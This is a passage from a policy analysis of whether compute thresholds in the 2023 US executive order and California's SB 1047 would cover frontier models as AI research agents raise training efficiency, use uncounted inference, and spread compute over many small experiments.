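At threefold a year it is 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24. This table adds the low end of MIRI's range:

| Improvement per year | Operations needed in October 2026 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

If the compute requirement fell 60-fold a year, after three years it would be below 10^21 operations, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. That is hard to believe, which is a reason not to extrapolate a catch-up rate that far.

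The training run needed may be larger than even the sixfold result implies. The calculation scales a run of 10^26 operations down to one about 200 times smaller, and a method that helps only in large runs loses some of its benefit at smaller sizes. Also, no known model in 2023 had been trained with 10^26 operations, so the capability used for comparison is itself a projection.

For the leading companies, it makes more sense to hold compute constant and estimate how much more it can achieve as methods improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of just under 10^26 operations in October 2026 is worth about 2.2 × 10^28 operations with the methods of October 2023. If it grows threefold, the run is worth about 2.7 × 10^27. Because the size of the run stays the same, this comparison doesn't require assuming that gains found in large runs carry over to small ones. At either rate, a model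 that the order would not have covered is well beyond any that could have been trained at its threshold when Biden signed it.

### Agents that lower their successors' compute

AI research includes finding these more efficient methods, and agents now do some of that work. Suppose a company trains an agent with 2 × 10^26 operations, which meets the order's trigger, and the agent helps find a training method that is three times as efficient. The company could then train an equally capable successor with 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If it used 9.5 × 10^25 instead, equivalent to 2.85 × 10^26 with the old method, the successor would be more capable than the agent that helped design it, but the company would not have to report it because its training compute would be below the trigger.

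This can happen even if the company isn't trying to avoid the rules. The order required reports so that the government would know when a company was building something more powerful. If automated research goes well, the government becomes less likely to find out from those reports.

Faster research also makes the threshold outdated sooner. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of the work and compute for experiments limits the rest. METR's range for Anthropic is higher. If efficiency alone improved 1.2 times as fast, the sixfold yearly gain would become 6^1.2, or about 8.6-fold. At twice the pace it would be 36-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in less than eight months.

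Progress appears to have sped up, though the cause is unclear. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Measures of overall capability did not speed up as much. OpenAI published the losses without the compute used, so either larger training runs or better algorithms could explain the faster drop. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

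Methods that work better at larger scale could hold this back, because an agent that can run only small experiments may never see their benefits. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He argues that companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of their training runs changes little in that time, so their figures include little benefit from growing scale. He offers this as a guess about company practice and asks companies to publish the data that would test it.

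*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that developers could have made half of the innovations it catalogued even under a cap of either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. The other half needed more, so monitoring compute may still help regulators.

### The largest models may still cross the line

Companies usually use some of an efficiency gain to train a better model, not just to reduce compute. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He expects Anthropic's next and larger pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27. These are one commenter's guesses,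 but if they are roughly right, the order and probably SB 1047 would have covered Anthropic's largest models, though not most of its others.

More compute does not guarantee a better research agent. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 but might not have covered a better research agent trained with less compute.

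Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, however, he expects that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even with no limits on its internal research. The size of a developer's largest run would then no longer indicate how much computing it uses in total. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it has asked lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and the new figures help its case.

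### The clause that California dropped

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 also covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute needed to meet that test would therefore have fallen as algorithms improved, without any new decision by a regulator.

By 2026, matching a 10^26-operation model of 2024 would take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, or 1.1 × 10^25 if it improved threefold. The clause would surely have caught the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, is a rough stand-in for a 10^26 model of 2024. It scored 137 on Anthropic's index, where Opus 5.5 scored 177.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, but that can hardly explain a 40-point gap.

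The clause would have been difficult to apply to borderline models. No 10^26 model from 2024 is known, so a developer would have had to compare its model with a hypothetical one, whose performance it would have had to estimate from the amount of compute. The clause would also have reached much smaller companies. Performing 2.8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic costs about $4 million on H100 chips at $2 an hour. A company could therefore have had the same duties as a frontier developer because of a model two years behind the frontier.

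The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill. The cost test in the final version exempted small developers, but it also exempted any company that built a frontier model cheaply.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that it could give the public a false sense of security by leaving out smaller, specialized models. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

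Newsom was right that the thresholds would miss dangerous models, but his reason doesn't fit the Claude models of 2026. Those that advanced the frontier are general-purpose systems from one of the richest AI companies, and they fall below 10^26 operations because their training was efficient. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold, so by Anthropic's account most of its 2026 models fall below that law's threshold too.

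## Does the computing used to run research agents count?

Inference does not count under either measure, however much a company uses, because both thresholds are based on the operations used to train a model. Running an agent to do research does not train it, since its weights stay the same. The one exception is reinforcement learning, where running the model is part of training it.

### The wording

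The order's trigger applies to a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The order mentions inference in section 3(b), whose definition of artificial intelligence describes systems that "use model inference to formulate options", but not in the threshold. It also treats training as narrower than development, since section 4.2(a) covers "training, developing, or producing" models while the threshold refers only to training. An agent that designs a training method or watches a training run for faults helps to develop the new model, but its inference, like the work done on a human engineer's laptop, is not part of the computing that trains the model.

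SB 1047 also covers models "trained using" a quantity of computing power, which is priced at the start of training, when nobody can know how much the model will later run. The bill did address some of what developers add to a finished model. Giving a model tools is a "post-training modification", and a copy of a covered model combined with other software is a covered model derivative. Most research agents are such a combination, with software that lets the model read files and run commands. But as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, these provisions apply only if the original model is covered. If it isn't, a company could run 10,000 copies with the best tools available and none of them would be covered.

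The order let the Commerce Department redefine its trigger, so the department could have added inference. Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the threshold for training compute but could not have replaced training compute with another measure.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice also have no inference threshold.

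### How much computing the agents use

Even at only two operations per weight per token, a large fleet of agents uses a great deal of computing. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents around the clock, each writing 100 tokens a second, on a model that uses 500 billion weights per token:

One token: 2 × (5 × 10^11) = 10^12 operations

All the agents: 10^12 × 100 × 10,000 = 10^18 operations per second

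One year: 10^18 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 operations

At this rate, about 32,000 agents would use 10^26 operations in a year. If the developer trained their model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the model's total would stay at 9 × 10^25 however long the agents ran.

The calculation leaves out what the agents read. An agent working on software reads files, logs and error messages, and each new token takes about as much computing to read as to write, although the system can reuse stored results for text it has already processed. If the agents process ten tokens in all for every one they write, about 3,200 agents would be enough to reach 10^26 operations.

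OpenAI has published enough to compare this with actual use, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August and 62% more than in September, and that the heaviest tenth of researchers used at least $23,000. These figures are based on list prices, not OpenAI's costs, and they rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work.

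Running time is a better guide to the number of agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. That equals about 1.9 agents running around the clock for each researcher, or about 1,900 for 1,000 researchers. On the assumptions above, those agents would use 6 × 10^24 operations a year for writing alone, or 6 × 10^25 if they process ten tokens for each one they write. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so the figure could be well outside this range. But a large company's research agents could plausibly use 10^26 operations a year soon, if they don't already.

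Researchers at OpenAI also value this inference highly compared with other computing. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents.

### How inference replaces training

A company can often get better results from the same weights by using more inference compute on a problem. The model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Several agents can also divide a problem and share what they find.

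Repeated attempts show most simply why this works. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.87

This only helps if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is possible in much of AI research. Automated tests can check code, and a training experiment can show whether a new method lowers a model's error, but there is no such test for whether a question was worth studying.

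Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on a request improves performance about as much as using 100 times more training compute. After that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos took these rates from an analysis that Villalobos published with David Atkinson at Epoch AI in 2023, and illustrated them with experiments on repeated attempts. On a mathematics benchmark, making ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times as much training compute. If that holds for three tenfold increases, 1,000 times as many attempts are worth 5^3, or 125, times as much training compute, which fits their general estimate. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times as much inference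 compute replaced slightly more than 100 times as much training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the researchers did not design these experiments to measure an exchange rate between training and inference, so the numbers are rough.

Even the low end of the range matters for a fixed threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half the order's threshold. If ten attempts help as much as five times the training compute, then on suitable tasks it performs like a model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The order would have required developers to report the larger model, but not the smaller one making ten attempts.

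### Does this break the thresholds?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that growing use of inference threatens the whole strategy of regulating AI by training compute. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth a 10^0.7-fold increase in pre-training, or about fivefold. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times more inference would then perform like one trained with:

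10^24 × 10^(0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

Ord expected the problem to start with a few important tasks. No company could use 100,000 times the usual inference on every customer's question, but it might do so for a few problems it cared about a great deal. In-house AI research fits that description well, because one good training method can justify many failed attempts.

He thought the main limit was that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't help. A model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more computing, and raising the plateau takes research. But he noted that the plateaus were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

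Later evidence mostly supports Ord where success is easy to score. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents working in parallel did far better than two human researchers on a problem with a numerical score. At OpenAI, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents finished without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Neither result isolates the effect of inference. OpenAI's agents ran on newer models by October, and its researchers may have become better at choosing tasks to delegate.

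Inference and training are also harder to separate than Ord's rule suggests, because a model must be trained to use a long chain of reasoning. Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same base model. With extra reasoning training and more time to answer, o1-high scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a cumulative count would have recorded only that small addition.

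More inference has helped less with research judgment. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November post complained of "AI slop" and said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pre-training for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

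### Attempts made during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the exception because the model uses inference to make its attempts during training. As with SB 1047's fine-tuning trigger, the better reading of "trained using" includes the computing for both the attempts and the weight updates that follow.

Counting only the computing used for weight updates would be odd, as DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero shows. The program played 25,000 games against itself, calling its model thousands of times to search for good moves, and then trained the model to predict the results of the search. It became a very strong player by repeating this cycle, but a count of the weight updates alone would leave out the search that found the better moves.

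A developer could reply that the attempts are synthetic data. Epoch AI reads the order as counting compute for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the European Union does count. The omitted compute can be large. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with GPT-4o came to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. But GPT-4o was a finished model, separate from the one in training. In reinforcement learning, the model in training usually makes the attempts itself, so generating them is much more plausibly part of its training.

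The same argument applies to running a reward model (a separate model that scores the attempts) during the process. However, the operations used to train the reward model beforehand count towards that model's own total, because they set its weights.

The choice of reading has become more important as reinforcement learning has grown. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. Growth that fast can't last long, but even a short period of it would be enough to make the attempts a large part of a model's total compute.

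Now suppose that the 10,000 agents from the earlier example spend a year doing research, and only afterwards does the company decide to train a successor on their transcripts. They have written about 3.2 × 10^13 tokens. The company keeps the best tenth and uses it to train a model that also has 500 billion weights in use per token:

Training on the transcripts: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 operations

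If pre-training took 8 × 10^25 operations, the successor's total is about 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. Adding the year of inference that produced the transcripts would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

That year of inference probably does not count. The agents were doing research at the time, and no model was learning from it. A later decision to reuse the transcripts doesn't change what the computing was for. If the same model had written the same tokens during reinforcement learning, the computing used to write them would probably have counted in full, even for the nine-tenths that the company threw away.

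Some cases fall between these. A company might plan from the start to train on its agents' transcripts, or it might update an agent's weights every night with the day's work. With nightly updates, the research looks much like a long reinforcement learning run, so the argument for counting the inference is strong. If the company only plans to train on the transcripts, whether the inference counts depends on the company's intentions, which a regulator would struggle to check.

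### Counting inference towards the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request. If its developer uses 1,000 times as much, the rule multiplies the training figure by 100, which brings the model to 10^26. (They put the heavier use at 10^15 operations, but that is 10,000 times as much.)

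The normal amount of inference is hard to determine. It is derived from the usual practice of increasing a model's training data in proportion to its size. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of weights, while inference compute per token grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and so with the square root of training compute. At about 20 tokens of data per weight, a model trained with 10^24 operations has roughly 9 × 10^10 weights and uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. The baseline of 10^11 operations per request is therefore closer to the compute needed for one token than for a whole answer. Taken literally, the rule would treat an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens as very heavy inference.

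The rule also measures inference per request, so it might miss a large fleet of agents. If 32,000 agents each do a separate, ordinary task, no single request is unusually large. If 1,000 of them attempt the same problem and the company keeps the best answer, that may count as one very large request or 1,000 ordinary ones. It also isn't clear what counts as a request when an agent works on its own for two days.

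A more basic difficulty is that when training ends, a developer doesn't know how much inference people will use. If a model became covered two years later because somebody kept running it, its developer would already have missed the deadlines for SB 1047's pre-training duties.

The amount also varies by user. The same weights could be below the threshold for a customer who asks short questions and above it for a laboratory that makes 10,000 attempts at each problem. Ord objects that the existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, and that if inference counted, whether an object crossed a threshold would depend on how people used it. This dependence on use matters less for in-house research, where the developer is the only user and can measure its own use, at least roughly. OpenAI's figures, for example, cover most, but not all, of its researchers' use of coding agents.

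Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that many developers would use inference to stay below a threshold, because it makes every use of the model more expensive. That is a good reason for a public chatbot, but a company doing its own research can choose the tasks that justify the expense, and OpenAI's spending suggests that it finds many of them worthwhile. Pistillo and Villalobos also worried that thresholds would be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding. If inference in those fields can match the effect of 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute, regulators would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^22 operations, and hundreds of models already exceed 10^23.

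Outsiders would find inference harder to monitor than training. A cloud provider can identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for a long training run, but inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, and recording them raises privacy problems. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But those 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates, and in automated AI research that company is also the one being regulated.

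A rule tied to one model might also shift the work to another. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the decline.

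Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. Before anyone used a model, its developer would know whether it qualified, and the answer would be the same for every user. Nearly any model good enough to do AI research would probably qualify. But the regulator would have to decide how much benefit from inference is enough, which Ord concedes is more complicated than comparing two numbers.

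## Do many small experiments add up to a covered training run?

Research agents use much of their inference to set up experiments. If an experiment trains a model, its operations count as training under both measures, but only towards that model's total. Both thresholds apply to a single model, not to a company's combined training across models.

Suppose agents run 2,000 experiments in a year, and each trains a new small model with 10^23 operations:

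2,000 × 10^23 = 2 × 10^26 operations

Together, the experiments use twice the threshold, but each uses only a thousandth of it. On H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% of maximum speed, one experiment costs about $139,000 and all of them about $278 million. The company would have no obligations for any of them unless the model learned mainly from biological sequences. In that case, the order's lower threshold would cover each experiment that used even slightly more than 10^23 operations.

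One sensible reason to count this way is that the thresholds were meant to pick out models that might be dangerous, and training 2,000 weak models doesn't produce a strong one. The company does learn from them how to train a strong one. Most of the duties also can only apply to a particular model. A developer can guard a model's weights or test it for dangerous abilities, but it is hard to see what either duty would mean for 2,000 models it has already deleted.

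### Could any reading join the runs?

Experiments are often more closely connected than these 2,000. Many share code and data, but that can't be enough to make them one model, because each run still produces its own weights. If shared code were enough, nearly everything a company trains would count as a single model.

A shared checkpoint is a better reason to count experiments together. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights partway through training, and a company can start many experiments from the same one. Suppose a checkpoint took 6 × 10^25 operations, and 100 experiments each add 10^24. If stages of training add up, each finished model took 6.1 × 10^25 operations. The company has used 1.6 × 10^26 in all, but no single model is above the order's threshold of 10^26. If the checkpoint had instead taken 9.95 × 10^25, all 100 models would be above the threshold, at 1.005 × 10^26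 each.

If the checkpoint is already a covered model, SB 1047 treats each experiment as fine-tuning. Each uses 10^24 operations, far below the bill's fine-tuning trigger of 3 × 10^25. The 100 experiments together use 10^26 operations, but the bill has no rule for adding up fine-tuning across separate copies, so the resulting models would all be covered model derivatives, not new covered models.

In a sweep, a company trains the same design many times with different settings and keeps the best result. Suppose a simple sweep has 20 runs of 10^25 operations each, and the company deletes all but the best model. That model was trained with 10^25 operations, because its weights would be exactly the same if the company had never run the other 19. One could argue that the "process" in BIS's definition of training includes all 20 runs, since discarded attempts in reinforcement learning probably count.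 But those attempts affect the weights, because the software compares them to calculate how the weights should change.

In some sweeps, the software stops the worst runs every few hours and restarts them from copies of the best, with slightly changed settings. The surviving weights then depend on comparisons with discarded runs. Neither the order nor the bill specifies whether "trained using" covers only the operations that changed the surviving weights or all the operations that the procedure needed.

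The case for joining runs is easiest to make when a company merges models by averaging their weights. Suppose it trains a checkpoint with 5 × 10^25 operations, makes 12 copies, trains each copy on different data with another 5 × 10^24, and averages the results:

5 × 10^25 + 12 × (5 × 10^24) = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

All of those operations helped to set the final weights, so the merged model should count as above 10^26, although no copy was above 5.5 × 10^25. Neither measure mentions merging, and a developer could argue that averaging is not training. Either way, this reasoning would cover few experiments, because in most research the company keeps only what it learned and discards the weights.

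### How much computing goes into experiments

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its computing budget in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI had told investors that it would spend $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it put research computing at $2 billion and all research and development (R&D) computing, including training, at $5 billion.

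It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, meaning those that produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run near the middle of those ranges would cost:

65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $374 million

All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the R&D total. Without the two-year assumption, the share would still be only about an eighth. But the investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the end of the year were projections.

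Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their R&D computing costs when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those costs with estimates for the models that the companies had released:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
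| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models the companies never released. On these estimates, even the two smaller companies each spent more than SB 1047's $100 million threshold on computing outside their final runs. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

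The table is in dollars, and a dollar buys fewer operations in experiments than in final training runs. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers look for bugs. Suppose OpenAI's chips ran at only 10% of their maximum speed outside the final runs. At $2 an hour per chip, $4.5 billion would buy about 8 × 10^26 operations, which is eight times the threshold and more than twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. Some of this computing was not training, and some may have gone into a large model that OpenAI never released, but OpenAI could still have run a great many experiments.

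Computing budgets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If a tenth of that went to experiments, it would equal the company's entire R&D computing budget for 2024.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, and safety work about 6%. Both figures exclude the computing that serves customers. Anthropic classified the work by its purpose and by who drives it, not by the size of the training run, so the figures don't show how much compute went into small experiments.

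The 12% is lower than the share of research tasks that Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is one level below full autonomy. Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, and had Claude judge how automated each kind of task was. Perhaps people still direct the work that uses the most computing, but the two figures cover different months and may define AI's role differently.

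Even with 12% of R&D computing, AI-driven research could use 10^26 operations within weeks. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You. If half of that was for R&D, a share chosen only for illustration, 12% of the R&D spending would be about $46 million a week. At $2 per H100-hour, and between 10% and 40% of maximum speed, it would take 3 to 12 weeks to use 10^26 operations. Some of those operations would be the agents' own inference, and the rest could be spread over any number of models.

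### What is speeding up the research?

METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some evidence of how much these experiments matter. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined data on models, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

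The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well they reflect messier work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. They tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny, so this assessment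 provides no outside confirmation of the 6% figure for safety work.

If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If the two had been contributing equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiment compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range for the labor increase is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted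 version.

Her calculation assumes that experiment compute didn't speed up along with labor. If Anthropic had tripled both, it would have tripled algorithmic progress with only three times the labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had every reason to expand both. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to:

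L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labor, including AI's work, and R is R&D compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold increase in L as help as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes.

In this model, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/R)^0.55, so extra compute becomes more valuable when AI raises L. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should keep adding it until R has grown by the same factor as L. With four times as much of both, labor multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and compute multiplies it by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, for a total of four. Labor therefore accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's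 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% has other causes.

Tadepalli also points to METR's interviews, in which one Anthropic researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another was limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that this doesn't rule out growth in R&D compute.

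The weak point is the constant price, which Barlark reports that Tadepalli himself considers probably false. Anthropic has to buy extra computing or take it away from training and customers, and each further unit is likely to cost more than the last. If it does, the company adds less compute and AI gets more of the credit. The same equation shows how much this matters when AI multiplies labor by four:

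| Rise in the cost of extra compute for each doubling of R&D compute | Growth in R&D compute | AI's share of the gain from labor and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8-fold | 63% | 50% |
| 100% | 1.6-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

The claim that AI's share is below half therefore fails if each doubling of R&D compute raises the cost of extra compute by more than about 15%, which seems quite likely at a company whose spending is growing fourfold a year. But if labor and compute substitute for each other less easily than in Greenblatt's model, compute accounts for a larger share. Tadepalli finds that AI's share then stays under 75% even if that cost quadruples with each doubling.

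The disagreement is partly about what it means to credit AI. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was also a cause of that purchase. METR's 80% could therefore be right about the cause, and Tadepalli could also be right about the inputs.

What happens next also depends on how easily labor can make up for limited compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reads the doubling as the result of more labor, unhindered by a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the view that compute is already a severe bottleneck, though it could still become one later. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is weaker evidence than Davidson supposes, because Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by adding compute.

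Who is right makes little difference to the thresholds. The agents' labor is inference, which neither measure counted. Research compute is spread over many runs, most of them probably far too small to meet a trigger. The thresholds might have registered faster growth in training compute, but METR ruled that out as the explanation. Tadepalli concludes that his result favors rules that restrict R&D compute. Such rules would have to apply to a company's total rather than to each model.

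### When would the government have found out?

A company usually tests methods on small models so that it can use the best ones in a large run. If that run exceeds 10^26 operations, the company has to report it under the order or meet SB 1047's duties. A regulator might therefore reasonably ignore the experiments and wait for the large run.

The notice could come early enough for the model itself. BIS's proposed rule would have required quarterly notices of runs planned for the next six months, so a company that plans far ahead would give notice three to six months before a run begins. If the company decided on a run only a month ahead, just after filing a quarterly report, its next report would come about two months into the run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run probably lasted from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model the following February, so even a notice two months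 into the run would have reached BIS about seven months before the release. SB 1047 would have been stricter, since many of its duties applied before training began.

The notice would have been a much later warning that research itself was speeding up. According to METR, Anthropic's progress accelerated from October 2025. The company's next large pre-training run, which Nesov, the LessWrong commenter, expects to exceed the threshold, is due in January 2027. The six-month window for that run opened in July 2026, and with quarterly reports BIS might have heard about it as late as October. By then, 9 to 12 months after the acceleration began, Anthropic would have made 18 to 24 months' worth of progress at double the earlier pace. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable may also have exceeded the threshold, and if they did, their runs would have led to an earlier report. BIS would have learned from such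 a report that a large run was planned or under way, but not necessarily how many experiments had led to it.

A larger run may also never happen. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, though Epoch thought training runs could grow quickly again as more computing became available. The order's trigger would not have required notice at any stage for the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however many experiments came before them.

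## Is a successor distilled from a covered model covered too?

A successor distilled from a covered model is usually not covered. If a company uses a large model to train a smaller one that starts with new weights and takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, neither measure clearly covers the smaller model. SB 1047 would have covered some successors that begin as copies of the larger model.

### How distillation works

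At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns only which token came next. In distillation, the developer also runs a trained model, the teacher, over the text and records its probabilities. The developer then adjusts the weights of the student, usually a smaller model, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

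The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text alone. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the text shows only that "Canberra" came next, while the probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "purple". According to Epoch AI, a student with a strong teacher can learn more from each operation than from ordinary pre-training.

Fine-tuning a copy differs from distillation because the copy starts with the teacher's weights, while a distilled student can start with random ones. Training on synthetic data is closer to distillation, and many people call it that too. The teacher generates text, and the student trains on it as on any other text, without using the teacher's probabilities.

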